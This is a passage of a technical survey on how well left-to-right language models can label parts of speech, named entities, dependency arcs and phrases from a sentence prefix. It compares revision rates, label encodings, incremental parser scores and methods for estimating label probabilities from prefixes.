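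They also gave the left-to-right network an extra layer that picks the best label sequence for the whole sentence. Its entity score rose from 70.78 to 86.30, close to the bidirectional network's, although the network itself still read only from left to right. Some of this gain may come from consistency, since the layer learns which labels can follow one another. Still, left-to-right states can support good full-sentence labels if the labels are chosen only after the last word. *Looking Right is Sometimes Right* (2024) argues that the causal mask also holds large language models back in sequence labelling.

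### How often taggers change an earlier label

A tagger can also relabel everything it has read after each new word. The share of first answers that it later changes is another measure of how much the tags depend on later words. If the first answers were the best possible from the prefix and the final ones were always correct, this share would be one minus the prefix ceiling. In the earlier example of a word that is a noun with probability 0.7, the tagger would change its answer 30% of the time, even though the prefix left the tag undecided every time.

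Real taggers do not meet these conditions. Beuck and colleagues' taggers later changed between 2.7% and 3.6% of their English tags, almost always within two words. TnT changed 2.9%, but its accuracy rose by only 1.0 percentage point. About two thirds of its changes brought no net gain, because they replaced one wrong tag with another, made a correct tag wrong, or merely offset such an error.

Madureira and Schlangen counted changes as a share of all labelling operations, including the first label each word receives. They tested BERT after ordinary training and after training on sentences that they had cut off at random points:

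| Labels and training | No delay | 1 word | 2 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tags, whole sentences | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| Part-of-speech tags, cut-off sentences | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Entities, whole sentences | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Entities, cut-off sentences | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

A share of 0.52 means slightly more than one change per word. Training BERT on cut-off sentences reduced the share to 0.05, while accuracy on full sentences fell only from 97.87% to 97.65%. The language was just as ambiguous as before, so BERT must have made most of its changes because it hadn't been trained on cut-off sentences. Revision rates from an encoder trained only on whole sentences are therefore a poor estimate of how many tags the prefix leaves undecided.

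BERT's states also change when no major reinterpretation is necessary. In the unambiguous comparison sentences of *When Only Time Will Tell*, adding the next word changed a word's state by an average cosine distance of 0.34 to 0.39, depending on sentence type. Adding the word after that changed it by 0.09 to 0.12.

Madureira, Kahardipraja and Schlangen (2023) found, in *The Road to Quality is Paved with Good Revisions*, that a Transformer that started over after every word changed at least one earlier part-of-speech tag at 19.29% of steps and at least one earlier entity label at 7.77%. For a version of TAPIR, a system that learns when to start over, the figures were 6.89% for tags and 2.62% for entity labels. Of TAPIR's revisions to part-of-speech tags, 45.0% affected only nearby words, 41.9% affected only distant ones, and the rest affected both. The distant revisions may still be consistent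 with the two-word range in the earlier experiments, because TAPIR appears to wait for more input before it relabels, so a correction can come well after the word that made it necessary.

Starting over takes a lot of computation for long texts. *Towards Incremental Transformers* (2021) examines a causally masked Transformer that needs less computation, and also tests delayed labels.

In the 2023 paper, Madureira and colleagues call it somewhat unfair to score early answers against full-sentence labels. They would prefer a reference that lists the labels still valid after each word, but such data are rarely available.

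### Names whose type or end is still open

The prefix may not determine a named entity's type or where it ends. "He criticised Washington" might continue with "again", which makes the tag of "Washington" B-LOC, or with "Post reporters", which makes it B-ORG. At "Washington", the model can predict the B fairly safely, because the capitalised word almost always starts a name, but not the type. The I-ORG tag of "Post" is easier to predict, since the model has already read "Washington" and the two words together identify a newspaper.

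In IOB, the end of a name shows only in the tag of the next word, which is O or B instead of I. By that point the model has read the next word, so the prefix usually determines whether the name has ended. Some other schemes have separate tags for the last word of a name and for one-word names, so the tag of "Washington" also depends on whether "Post" follows.

Even an inside tag can depend on a later word. In "Will Smith arrive on time?", "Will" is O and "Smith" is B-PER. In "Will Smith arrived on time", the tags are B-PER and I-PER. The two sentences are identical up to the verb, so neither word's tag can be determined before then.

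Popovič and Färber (2024), in *Embedded Named Entity Recognition using Probing Classifiers*, describe EMBER, which labels names while a causal model generates text. It leaves the model unchanged and adds two probes. One predicts an IOB tag from the hidden state at each token. The researchers expect this probe to give different types to different tokens in "New York Film Festival", because "New York" by itself is a place and the full name is an event. The other probe uses attention weights to find where each name starts and ends. EMBER then gives the whole name the type predicted at its last token, where the model has read the most context.

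To test whether a name runs from token i to token j, the second probe can use the attention to token i from either token j or the token after j. Using the later token raised F1 by 1.4 to 4.2 points across all seven models. The next token often makes clear whether "New York" is a complete name or the start of a longer one. In one example, EMBER first labels "Paul" as a complete name, then corrects it to "Paul Atreides" once the model has processed the "is" that follows.

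For GPT-2 XL, the F1 scores on two standard collections were as follows:

| Method | CoNLL-2003 | OntoNotes 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Each token keeps its own predicted tag | 71.09 | 64.41 |
| The name takes its last token's type | 90.47 | 79.36 |
| Type from the last token, with the correct extent given | 95.46 | 92.73 |

A name counts as correct only if its whole extent and type are right, so one early token with the wrong type makes the whole name count as wrong. The low scores in the first row therefore do not mean that the model fails to represent names. The last row suggests that the type is usually recoverable by the end of the name and that finding the name's extent is harder. Newer models did not change these results much. On the test sets, the larger of two Llama 3.2 models scored 86.04 and 79.05, while GPT-2 XL scored 85.14 and 79.26.

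*ToMMeR* (2025) detects where entity mentions begin and end, but not their types, from the early layers of frozen language models. A model's representation of an entity can also contain enough information to reproduce the entity's name. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) describes trained vectors that prompt a model to write out a complete mention from this representation.

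Waiting until the end of a name to label it doesn't help if the words that determine its type come later. EMBER labels "Harry Potter" as a person in "Harry Potter is a book title", but correctly labels it as a work of art in "The book is titled Harry Potter". Popovič and Färber consider this an inherent limitation of their method, though one with a limited effect on their overall scores. They tested only English and expect lower accuracy in languages where the deciding context more often follows the name.

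### Words that span several tokens

A word's tag can also be uncertain until the model reads its last token. Suppose a tokenizer splits "happily" into "happi" and "ly", and "happiness" into "happi" and "ness". The earlier words may make the adverb or the noun more likely, but only the last token determines the tag.

Madureira and Schlangen took each word's label from its first piece, as is usual for BERT. This loses little in BERT, because the state at the first piece also depends on the rest of the word. In a causal model, the last piece is a better choice, because only its state depends on the whole word. EMBER takes a name's type from its last token, which has the same advantage.

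Even at a word's last piece, the model may not be able to tell that the word is complete. GPT-2's tokenizer attaches each space to the word after it, so "duck" could still continue with "ling". A researcher who collects states from the last piece of each word uses later text to find that piece, so every "duck" in the data is a complete word. The model's state at "duck" must also allow for "duckling". A probe trained on these states estimates the probability of each tag given the prefix and the fact that the word ended there, which can differ slightly from the probability given the tokens alone. Using the state one token later would remove the doubt about the word's end, but that state also contains information about the next word.

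## Arcs and phrases whose other end has not been read

When a causal model reaches a word, it has read the word that the tag describes, even if the tag is still uncertain. It may not have read the other end of the word's arc. If the head is at position h and the dependent at position d, the model has read both once it reaches position max(h, d). This is the dependent's own position if the head is on the left, and h − d words later if the head is on the right. In "The dog that my sister found barked", the subject "dog" comes five words before its head, "barked".

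Reading both words of an arc is often not enough to determine it. The table lists each arc in "My friends eat rice with fish", using the Universal Dependencies scheme and the reading in which the fish is part of the dish. The last column gives the first position after which no ordinary continuation changes the arc.

| Word | Head | Side of the head | Both ends read at | Arc settled at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
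| 1 My | friends | right | 2 friends | 3 eat |
| 2 friends | eat | right | 3 eat | 3 eat |
| 3 eat | artificial root | none | 3 eat | 3 eat |
| 4 rice | eat | left | 4 rice | 5 with |
| 5 with | fish | right | 6 fish | 7 full stop |
| 6 fish | rice | left | 6 fish | 7 full stop |

Several arcs need an extra word because a different next word could change them. "My friends" could continue with "list", which would then be the head of "My". "Rice" could modify a following "pudding", and "fish" could modify a following "sauce". The head of the last word also depends on what that word is. If it were "chopsticks" instead of "fish", its head would be "eat". The model has already read both candidate heads, but it can't choose between them until it reads the last word.

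### How many heads are on the right

The share of arcs whose head is on the right differs greatly between languages. In the treebanks used in *On the Challenges of Fully Incremental Neural Dependency Parsing*, it is 30% in Arabic, 38% in Indonesian, 41% in Vietnamese, 49% in Basque, 55% in French, 57% in English, 64% in Chinese and 69% in Tamil. A causal model therefore computes its state at more than half of English words before it has read their heads.

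These shares depend partly on the annotation scheme. Universal Dependencies makes "with" a dependent of "fish", so its head is on the right. A variant, Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD), treats prepositions, subordinating conjunctions and auxiliaries as heads. It attaches "with" to "rice" and "fish" to "with", so both heads are on the left. Kahane, Peng and Gerdes (2023) note in *Word order flexibility* that French and Italian were mostly head-final in an earlier count based on Universal Dependencies, but have 76% and 77% of their heads on the left under SUD. The SUD count leaves out determiners, and including them would lower these figures.

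Changing the annotation scheme can replace a head that the model has not read with one that it has, but which word is the head may still be uncertain. Under SUD, the head of "with" is "rice" if the next word is "fish" and "eat" if the next word is "chopsticks", so the model still has to guess the head when it reads "with".

### Writing a tree as one label per word

A probe or a hypothesis function needs one value for each word, while a tree is a set of links between words. Researchers who wanted to parse sentences with ordinary taggers have worked out several ways to convert one into the other. Strzyz, Vilares and Gómez-Rodríguez (2019), in *Viable Dependency Parsing as Sequence Labeling*, compare four:

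- The head index gives the position of the word's head in the sentence.
- The head offset gives the distance to the head, h − d, which is positive if the head is on the right.
- The tag-based offset counts only words with a certain tag, as in "the first noun to the right".
- Bracket strings mark the two ends of each arc with a matching pair of symbols.

In the bracket notation, a dependent whose head is on the right has `<` in its label, and the head has the matching `\`. If the head is on the left, the head has `/` and the dependent has `>`. A program reads the labels from left to right and stores each opening bracket, `<` or `/`. When it reaches a closing bracket, `\` or `>`, it creates the arc. The arc therefore appears at the later of its two ends, which is the first position where the model has read both words.

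The next table shows the example sentence in these notations. The last column gives the brackets for the same sentence with "chopsticks" as its last word.

| Word | Head index | Head offset | Brackets | Brackets with "chopsticks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 My | 2 | +1 | `<` | `<` |
| 2 friends | 3 | +1 | `\ <` | `\ <` |
| 3 eat | 0 | −3 | `\ > /` | `\ > / /` |
| 4 rice | 3 | −1 | `> /` | `>` |
| 5 with | 6 | +1 | `<` | `<` |
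| 6 fish | 4 | −2 | `\ >` | `\ >` |

The `>` on "eat" closes a bracket that the artificial root opens before the first word.

Head index, head offset and tag-based offset are forward-looking labels. "With" has head index 6 and head offset +1, and both values refer to a word the model hasn't read. If the next words were "fresh fish" or "some fresh fish", the head offset would be +2 or +3. The bracket label would be `<` in all three cases, because it only shows that a head will follow. The tag-based offset would also stay the same, since "fish" is the first noun to the right each time.

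The prefix doesn't determine bracket strings, although *On the Challenges of Fully Incremental Neural Dependency Parsing* classifies them as not forward-looking because no bracket refers to a specific later word. The table's last two columns differ at "eat" and "rice", two or three words before the sentences do. At "eat", the label encodes how many dependents will follow on the right, and the model can only estimate that number. Closing brackets are much safer because they refer to words already read, so a researcher who wants a hypothesis function for arcs in a causal model could use them alone.

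The position of the opening brackets also affects what the model has to predict. The table puts each bracket on the word at that end of the arc, as in the simplified version in *Dependency Graph Parsing as Sequence Labeling* (Ezquerro, Vilares and Gómez-Rodríguez, 2024). The 2019 paper by Strzyz and colleagues puts each opening bracket on the following word. The `<` for "My" is then part of the label of "friends", so the model has read one more word before it has to predict whether "My" has a head on the right. Even with no added delay, a parser that uses these labels predicts the opening brackets, which are half of the total, one word late.

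Crossing arcs are a problem for plain brackets because a closing bracket always matches the most recent opening bracket of its kind. *Bracketing Encodings for 2-Planar Dependency Parsing* (Strzyz, Vilares and Gómez-Rodríguez, 2020) adds a second set of brackets for arcs that cross those in the first set. Together, the two sets cover about 99.9% of cases. Few arcs cross in most languages, but 10% did in the paper's Ancient Greek treebank.

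Shorter labels can depend more on later words. Bracket strings have no maximum length, since a word can have any number of dependents. A later scheme replaces them with 16 possible labels, each made of four yes-or-no values: whether the head is on the left or right, whether the word is its head's outermost dependent on that side, whether it has dependents on the left, and whether it has any on the right. *Hierarchical Bracketing Encodings for Dependency Parsing as Tagging* (Ezquerro, Vilares and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number to 12 by writing fewer brackets for an arc if a longer arc covers it and shares one of its ends. In both schemes, the label of "rice" differs between the "fish" and "chopsticks" sentences, even though its head is "eat" in both. With "chopsticks", "eat" has another dependent further right, so "rice" is no longer the outermost one and its arc lies under a longer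 arc. Such compact labels are convenient for a parser that has read the whole sentence, but when a causal model has to predict them, a word's label can be uncertain because of other words even though its own arc is already settled.

Some of these notations already serve as probe targets. Muñoz-Ortiz, Vilares and Gómez-Rodríguez (2023), in *Assessment of Pre-Trained Models Across Languages and Grammars*, train a single linear layer to predict head offsets, brackets or parser actions from the frozen states of multilingual encoders, and compare the results with those from randomly weighted encoders. The comparison is worth making because for Guajajara, a language with only 284 annotated sentences and none in the pretraining data, the random version of XLM-RoBERTa scored 35.3 with brackets and the pretrained version 19.0. All the encoders are bidirectional, so the head offset is a fair target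 for them, but it would not be for a causal model.

### Parsers that must label each word at once

*On the Challenges of Fully Incremental Neural Dependency Parsing*, by Ana Ezquerro, Carlos Gómez-Rodríguez and David Vilares, measures how much this matters in practice. They trained parsers on treebanks of 12 languages. Their left-to-right encoders were an LSTM (a recurrent network) trained from scratch and two pretrained causal models, mGPT and the smallest version of BLOOM, with 560 million parameters. The controls were a bidirectional LSTM and XLM-RoBERTa, a pretrained bidirectional encoder. In parsers with a delay, the small network that predicted a word's labels also received the encoder's states at the next one or two words.

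The measure is the unlabelled attachment score, the percentage of words that receive the correct head. With no delay, the best left-to-right parser for each language was on average 11.2 points behind the best parser with a bidirectional encoder. The gap ranged from 5.3 points in Telugu to 23.1 in Chinese. These are the best scores for English at each delay:

| Method, English | No delay | 1 word | 2 words |
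|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-looking labels | 61.5 | 81.9 | 85.6 |
| Bracket labels | 74.7 | 88.1 | 88.7 |
| Transition-based parser | 72.9 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

The best English control without delay scored 91.6.

Even the 61.5 in the first row includes many correct guesses about unread words. Only about 43% of English arcs have their head on the left or at the artificial root. If the parser found all of those, it would still need to guess roughly a third of the unread heads correctly to reach 61.5. After "the", for example, it can guess that the head is the next word and will often be right.

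With bracket labels, the parser chooses a head only when the arc closes. To attach "with", it first needs only to predict that a head will follow, and it can identify the head after reading "fish". If this is why bracket labels have an advantage without delay, the advantage should be larger in languages with more heads on the right. The scores fit this prediction. Brackets were ahead by 1.1 points in Arabic, 4.9 in Indonesian, 13.2 in English and 13.3 in Chinese. Across all 12 languages, the advantage correlates with the share of heads on the right at about 0.67. Tamil fits less well because it has the largest share of heads on the right but an advantage of only 8.2 points.

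Reading direction explains the difference here, since forward-looking labels work well when the encoder can read the whole sentence. In 2019, Strzyz and colleagues tested a bidirectional LSTM on English newspaper text. It scored 93.99 with tag-based offsets, 93.45 with brackets and 91.05 with head offsets. It scored only 45.41 with the plain head index, which counts positions from the start of the sentence, so that label was difficult to predict even with every word available.

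With one more word, the best forward-looking labels caught up with brackets on average across the 12 languages, scoring 77.9 against 77.8. All of these best scores came from tag-based offsets, and the best results with plain head offsets still averaged 71.7. This gap is plausible because an extra adjective before a noun changes the plain offset but not the tag-based one.

However, the tag-based scores also rose in every language with XLM-RoBERTa when the parser received the state of the next word. In English, they rose from 78.3 to 90.7. That encoder had already read the entire sentence, so the extra state gave it no new words. Something else must have lowered the tag-based scores when the parser had no delay, and the English rise from 61.5 to 81.9 may partly have the same cause. Plain head offsets are the safer comparison. With the left-to-right LSTM, their scores rose from 60.5 to 78.3,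 nearly as large a gain.

### How much of the gap comes from unread words

The 11.2-point gap is between the best encoder of each kind. In English, the best left-to-right score came from mGPT and the best control score from XLM-RoBERTa, two models that differ in training data, training task and size as well as reading direction. We therefore cannot tell from the gap alone how much a parser loses because it cannot read ahead.

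The two LSTMs allow a closer comparison. They had the same kind of input, the same number of layers and the same training procedure, and neither was pretrained. Taking the best score of each for every language reduces the average gap from 11.2 to 9.1 points. About four fifths of the gap thus remains. The English scores, with brackets in a single set, were as follows:

| Encoder and labels, English | No delay | 1 word | 2 words |
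|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right LSTM, head offset | 60.5 | 78.3 | 82.6 |
| Left-to-right LSTM, brackets | 74.4 | 82.5 | 83.9 |
| Bidirectional LSTM, head offset | 88.9 | 87.3 | 86.8 |
| Bidirectional LSTM, brackets | 87.1 | 84.6 | 84.7 |

The bidirectional LSTM did not improve when it received more states, so the left-to-right network's gains probably come from the new words rather than the larger input. If the left-to-right network were simply worse at parsing, one more word would probably not help it this much. The comparison is imperfect because the bidirectional network also has a second set of recurrent weights.

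Another flaw makes the gap look smaller. Both LSTMs received part-of-speech tags as input, which probably gave the left-to-right network some information about later words. For example, a noun tag disambiguates "duck" before the network reads the words that follow. The tags may help explain why an LSTM trained from scratch scored 74.4 in English while the much larger mGPT, which did not receive them, scored 74.7.

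Longer delays sometimes lowered the scores. With one more word of delay, the best bracket score fell from 67.3 to 62.4 in Tamil and from 69.7 to 65.8 in Marathi. Since more input cannot lower the prefix ceiling, these drops must come from the parsers' training. The scores are therefore only rough evidence about the ceiling.

They also differ from probe scores because training adjusted the pretrained encoders as well as the small network on top. Training could therefore change mGPT's states to make arcs easier to predict, which cannot happen when a probe is trained on a frozen model.

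### Phrases and the next word

A phrase also has two ends, and a causal model reads the first word long before the last. In the Penn Treebank, verb phrases of more than one word average about 11 words. The model may also be unable to tell whether a longer phrase has started. After "eat rice", the noun phrase might be "rice" alone, or "rice" might be the first word of "rice with fish".

Ezquerro, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares (2024), in *From Partial to Strictly Incremental Constituent Parsing*, carried out a similar study of phrase structure in nine languages. One of their parsers predicts a label that compares each word with the next. The label contains the number of phrases that include both words and the type of the smallest such phrase. In the example, S is the whole sentence, and NP, VP and PP are noun, verb and prepositional phrases:

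| Words compared | "rice with fish" | "rice with chopsticks" |
|---|---|---|
| My, friends | 2, NP | 2, NP |
| friends, eat | 1, S | 1, S |
| eat, rice | 2, VP | 2, VP |
| rice, with | 3, NP | 2, VP |
| with, last word | 4, PP | 3, PP |

The label in each row belongs to the first word of the pair. At "friends", the parser has to output which phrases "friends" shares with "eat" before it has read "eat". Each label depends by definition on the next word, so a one-word delay gives the parser that word. At "rice", a one-word delay isn't enough, because the label also depends on whether "fish" or "chopsticks" follows "with".

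The other parser adds each new word to a partial tree without labeling that word's relation to the next one, so it never has to describe a word it has not yet read. It also has to guess when it reaches "with", because it can either place a new prepositional phrase directly in the verb phrase, as "chopsticks" would require, or build a larger noun phrase around "rice", as "fish" would require.

These are the best F1 scores for English. The left-to-right scores all come from mGPT, and the control is XLM-RoBERTa with the same two methods and no delay:

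| Method, English | No delay | 1 word | 2 words | Bidirectional control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels that compare neighbouring words | 57.4 | 82.3 | 86.1 | 93.1 |
| Transition-based parser | 85.7 | 90.9 | 91.6 | 94.5 |

One more word raises the label-based score by 24.9 points and the transition-based parser's score by 5.2. Much of the larger gain therefore comes from how the labels are defined, and it overstates how much information about phrases the state at "rice" lacks. With a bidirectional encoder, the two methods are 1.4 points apart, so the labels work almost as well once the next word is available. The 19.7-point difference between the two gains is only a rough measure of the labels' effect, because the transition-based parser can also use the tree it has built so far.

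Across the nine languages, mGPT averaged 65.7, 81.3 and 83.6 with the labels at the three delays, and 82.2, 86.7 and 87.6 with the transition-based parser. In both cases, the second extra word helped much less than the first. Ezquerro and colleagues also found that the effect of delay depends on the type of phrase. In Hebrew, delay mattered a great deal for subordinate clauses but hardly at all for adjective phrases.

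Pretraining had a large effect in this study. With no delay, the English transition-based parser scored 77.2 with an LSTM trained from scratch, 83.5 with BLOOM and 85.7 with mGPT, although all three encoders read from left to right. The 8.5-point gap between the LSTM and mGPT is about as large as the 8.8-point gap between mGPT and the bidirectional control. The study reports no F1 scores for a bidirectional LSTM, so we can't separate the effects of reading direction and pretraining as clearly as in the dependency study.

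### Larger and newer models

The causal models in both studies are small by current standards. In preliminary tests for the 2023 study, larger versions of BLOOM, with up to 3 billion parameters, did not significantly improve the results. The researchers could not run the full 176-billion-parameter version. A stronger model might estimate the next words more accurately and so come closer to the prefix ceiling.

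No one seems to have repeated these zero-delay tests with a much larger causal model. *Bringing Emerging Architectures to Sequence Labeling in NLP* (2025) still uses masked bidirectional models, partly because of the 2023 results and partly because training large generative models would cost much more. *Step-by-step Instructions and a Simple Tabular Output Format Improve the Dependency Parsing* (2025) does use large language models as parsers, but the model receives the complete sentence before writing out the tags, the heads and the relations in three steps. By the time it writes the head of "with", it has already read "fish", so its accuracy does not show what its state contained when it first read "with".

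## Estimating label probabilities from a prefix

Parser scores are only a rough guide to what a prefix determines. To judge a probe at "duck", a researcher therefore needs to estimate the probability of each label given the prefix, such as 0.7 for the noun, instead of using the single label from the finished sentence. The estimate can come from sampled continuations, an ordinary parser run on the cut-off text, a parser that computes probabilities as it reads, or people.

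### Sampling continuations

Aina and Linzen (2021), in *The Language Model Understood the Prompt was Ambiguous*, had a causal model complete each prefix 100 times, drawing one word at a time at random according to the model's probabilities until the text was long enough to contain a complete sentence. They cut each completion at the sentence boundary, ran a dependency parser on it, and used a set of rules to convert the parser's output for the ambiguous word into one of two readings. The share of completions with a given reading estimates that reading's probability.

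They tested GPT-2 and an LSTM on prefixes from experiments with human readers:

| Prefix (ambiguous word last) | Reading counted | GPT-2 | LSTM | Parser agrees with linguist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The employees understood the contract | subject of a new clause | 0.27 | 0.19 | 99% |
| Even though the band left the party | subject of the main clause | 0.03 | 0.04 | 95% |
| Mary thinks that the pants suit | verb | about 0.4 | about 0.4 | 91% |

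The estimates are averages over 20 or 21 prefixes of each kind. In the last row, the individual prefixes varied widely around the average.

Suppose that 70 of 100 completions of "I watched her duck" make "duck" a noun. The estimate is 0.70, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{100}} \approx 0.046$$

With 100 completions, an estimate of 0.70 has a two-standard-error range of 0.61 to 0.79. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take 2,100 completions. A reading with a probability of 0.03 fails to appear in 100 completions about 5% of the time. If two readings are equally likely, the larger share in 100 completions averages 0.54 instead of 0.50, so the estimated ceiling is slightly too high. At 100 completions per word, a corpus of 10,000 words needs a million completions and as many parses.

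More samples don't remove the parser's errors. If the parser chose the wrong reading in 9% of the completions for each reading, a true probability of 0.70 would come out as about 0.66. For the construction in the second row, the parser often labelled a subject as an object, so Aina and Linzen added a rule to correct this.

The estimates also depend on the sampling settings. Text generators often draw only from the most probable words, which makes the text more fluent but favours the more common reading. When Aina and Linzen restricted GPT-2 to the top words that together cover 60% of the probability, the first estimate in the table fell from 0.27 to 0.22. Estimating the posterior therefore requires samples from the full distribution. Aina and Linzen also discarded completions that extended the last word of the prefix, for example from "suit" to "suitable". This is appropriate for a comparison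 with probes, whose training data contain only complete words.

*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) uses a measure that takes less computation because it needs only one run of the model per prefix. It compares the probabilities of next tokens that fit different readings, such as a full stop for the object reading and "was" for the subject reading. On prefixes like the one in the table's first row, the small model Pythia-70m gave "was" the higher probability, whereas GPT-2's completions mostly had the object reading. The models and sentences differ, but the measure could also cause such a reversal, because it leaves out "by", "very" and many other words that can continue the object reading.

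Another quick measure is surprisal, the negative log probability of a word. For the first construction, Aina and Linzen calculated how much higher the disambiguating word's surprisal was than in an unambiguous version of the sentence. Across prefixes, this difference had a rank correlation of −0.70 with the sampled probabilities for GPT-2 and −0.81 for the LSTM. Surprisal ranks prefixes much as sampling does, but it doesn't give the probability of a label.

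### Sampling from the model under study

If the same model supplies both the hidden states and the continuations, the estimate describes the probabilities that model assigns. GPT-2 gave the main-clause reading of words like "party" an average probability of 0.03. If English writers chose this reading 20% of the time, a probe that output 0.03 from GPT-2's states would still match the target. Some agreement between the probe and the target is also guaranteed, because the model computes its continuations from the states that the probe reads.

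Label probabilities estimated from a model's own continuations are the right target for testing whether its states agree with what it goes on to generate. An estimate of the prefix ceiling should come from a different and preferably stronger model, and be checked against corpus counts for prefixes that are common enough. A second model reduces the circularity but doesn't remove it, since models trained on similar text may make the same wrong predictions.

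### Running a parser on the cut-off text

It is much cheaper to cut the sentence after the current word, run an ordinary parser on the fragment and take the probabilities that it outputs for each label. But in the training data of such a parser, the input always ends where the sentence ends. The parser therefore estimates

$$\Pr(y_t = k \mid w_1,\ldots,w_t \text{ and the sentence ends at } w_t)$$

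Parsing a prefix as if it were a complete sentence can give label probabilities far from the prefix posterior. If "I know that" is a complete sentence, "that" is a pronoun. But most longer sentences that begin this way probably continue with a clause, which makes "that" a conjunction. A dependency parser must also choose every word's head from within the prefix. In "the dog bit the", it has to attach the last "the" to an earlier word, although the real head is still to come.

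Madureira and Schlangen compared two remedies. They gave a BERT tagger increasingly long prefixes of each sentence and counted how often all its tags for a prefix matched the ones it gave those words in the full sentence. For parts of speech, training on truncated sentences instead of complete ones raised the share of matching prefixes from 30% to 93%. Having GPT-2 write one continuation for each prefix before BERT tagged it raised the share to 90% without retraining BERT. These continuations had almost nothing in common with the real ones, so most of the gain probably came from giving BERT something that resembled a complete sentence.

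The comparison measures whether single tags agree with the tagger's own final output, so it doesn't show which remedy gives better probabilities. In principle, training on cut-off sentences moves the tagger's probabilities toward the posterior, as it does for a probe trained on full-sentence labels. One continuation per prefix gives only one sampled label.

### Probabilities for whole trees

In *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty*, Zhou, Stanojević and Hale (2026) train a dependency parser in a similar way. Its input is the prefix followed by one mask symbol for each unread word or punctuation mark. For "The old man the boat.", in which "man" is a verb, the input after three words is "The old man" and three masks. In 90% of training cases, they mask the end of the sentence from a random position, but the target is still the tree of the full sentence.

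The parser is a fine-tuned version of RoBERTa, a bidirectional encoder. It gives every possible arc e a positive score φ(e), and the probability of a tree t is

$$p(t) = \frac{\prod_{e \in t} \phi(e)}{\sum_{t'} \prod_{e \in t'} \phi(e)}$$

The sum in the denominator covers all possible trees, and a sentence of 10 words has a billion of them. The Matrix-Tree Theorem makes this sum feasible to compute by expressing it as the determinant of a matrix built from the scores. Adding up the probabilities of the trees that contain a certain arc gives the probability of that arc, so the parser can also supply a distribution over the possible heads of each word.

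Zhou and colleagues call the distribution over trees a syntactic belief. They measure how far a new word shifts it, from q before the word to p after it, with the Rényi divergence

$$D_\alpha(p \,\|\, q) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1} \log \sum_t p(t) \left(\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}\right)^{\alpha - 1}$$

As α approaches 1, this divergence becomes the KL divergence used earlier for probes. A higher α gives more weight to the most probable trees. Suppose there are only two trees, and a new word raises the probability of one from 0.05 to 0.95. The divergence is 3.8 bits as α approaches 1 and 4.2 bits at α = 2. If a word leaves the trees' probabilities unchanged, the divergence is 0, even if the word's surprisal is high.

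The researchers compared this measure with the reading times of 2,000 people on garden-path sentences, whose most likely first reading turns out to be wrong. There were three types, with 24 sentences of each. Only the belief update ranked the three types correctly by difficulty. Surprisal predicted that the hardest type would be about as difficult as the easiest. All the measures underestimated how much readers slowed down, though a higher α brought the belief update closer. Within a type, the belief update was no better than the other measures at predicting which sentences were harder.

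These results are only indirect evidence about the parser's probabilities. Ordering three constructions correctly requires the large shifts to be roughly right, but the probability for a single prefix depends on its individual words, and the measure had no advantage at that level. The parser found the correct head for 94% of words in complete sentences, but for only 78% in complete and masked sentences together. Some of this difference must come from heads that no parser could know from the prefix.

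The masks also show the parser how much of the sentence is left, as the dashes on the screen did for the human readers. If only one mask follows "I know that", it probably stands for a full stop, which makes "that" a pronoun. A causal model doesn't have this information, so a fair target would be the parser's output averaged over plausible sentence lengths.

### Adding up unfinished parses

A probabilistic grammar can give the posterior without sampling. Each rule has a probability, for example 0.3 for expanding a noun phrase into a determiner and a noun. The probability of a parse is the product of the probabilities of its rules. *An Efficient Probabilistic Context-Free Parsing Algorithm that Computes Prefix Probabilities* (Stolcke, 1993) extends Jay Earley's left-to-right method to compute the prefix probability, the total probability of all sentences that begin with the given words.

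After each word, the parser holds a set of states, each recording a rule and how much of its right-hand side the parser has matched. Each state has a forward probability, the summed probability of all partial parses that lead to it. The prefix probability is the sum of the forward probabilities of the states that have just read the current word. The parser does not need to calculate anything for the unread words, because the probabilities of all the ways the grammar can complete a partial parse sum to 1.

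The same forward probabilities also give the posterior probability of a tag. Suppose they sum to 0.00014 over the states in which "duck" is a noun and 0.00006 over those in which it is a verb. The prefix probability is the total, 0.00020, so the posterior probability of the noun tag is 0.00014 / 0.00020 = 0.7. Rules that can apply to their own output, such as one that expands a noun phrase into a noun phrase and a prepositional phrase, lead to infinitely many partial parses. Stolcke uses a matrix inverse to sum the resulting infinite series exactly. *A Fast Algorithm for Computing Prefix Probabilities* (Nowak and Cotterell, 2023) gives a faster version of another exact method.

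The result is exact for the grammar but not for English. In a context-free grammar, the choice of rule depends only on the symbol it expands, so a simple grammar gives "duck" the same odds of being a noun after "I watched her" as after "I cooked her".

Neural grammars avoid this assumption by using the entire partial tree to predict the next word or parsing step, but this makes the exact sum intractable. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, use beam search, which keeps only a fixed number of the most probable partial parses after each word. Eisape and colleagues run a similar search over the parser actions that a probe predicts. The estimated posterior of a label is the share of the beam's total probability that belongs to parses with that label.

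Beam search underestimates the probability of rare readings because it drops them first. Timkey and colleagues found that the parses were generally very poor when the beam held only one. With 2 to 10, the parses were reasonable, but the search tended to lose the reading that later proved correct. Even with 1,000, the beam often contained only parses with the wrong reading. A label may therefore still be possible given the prefix even if its beam estimate is 0.

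### Human completions

People can also complete a fragment, and an annotator can then count how many completions reflect each reading. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) compares an experiment of this kind with sampled text. In the experiment, Roger van Gompel and colleagues had participants read a sentence and then complete a fragment such as "While the nurse washed". The verb had an object in 33.6% of completions after a garden-path sentence and in 29.1% after a version with a comma that prevented the wrong reading.

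Ding gave 12 language models the same kind of task. In seven of the eight Llama and Qwen models, the difference was opposite to that in people. Up to 29% of completions after a garden-path sentence were themselves garden-path sentences without a comma, as in "While the nurse washed the baby cried", where "washed" has no object. Without these completions, all 12 models showed a difference in the same direction as people. The human participants had answered aloud, without punctuation.

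The same difficulty arises in any comparison between people and models, not only in this experiment on the effect of a preceding sentence. A written comma often reveals the structure, and a model may copy the punctuation style of the text before the prefix.

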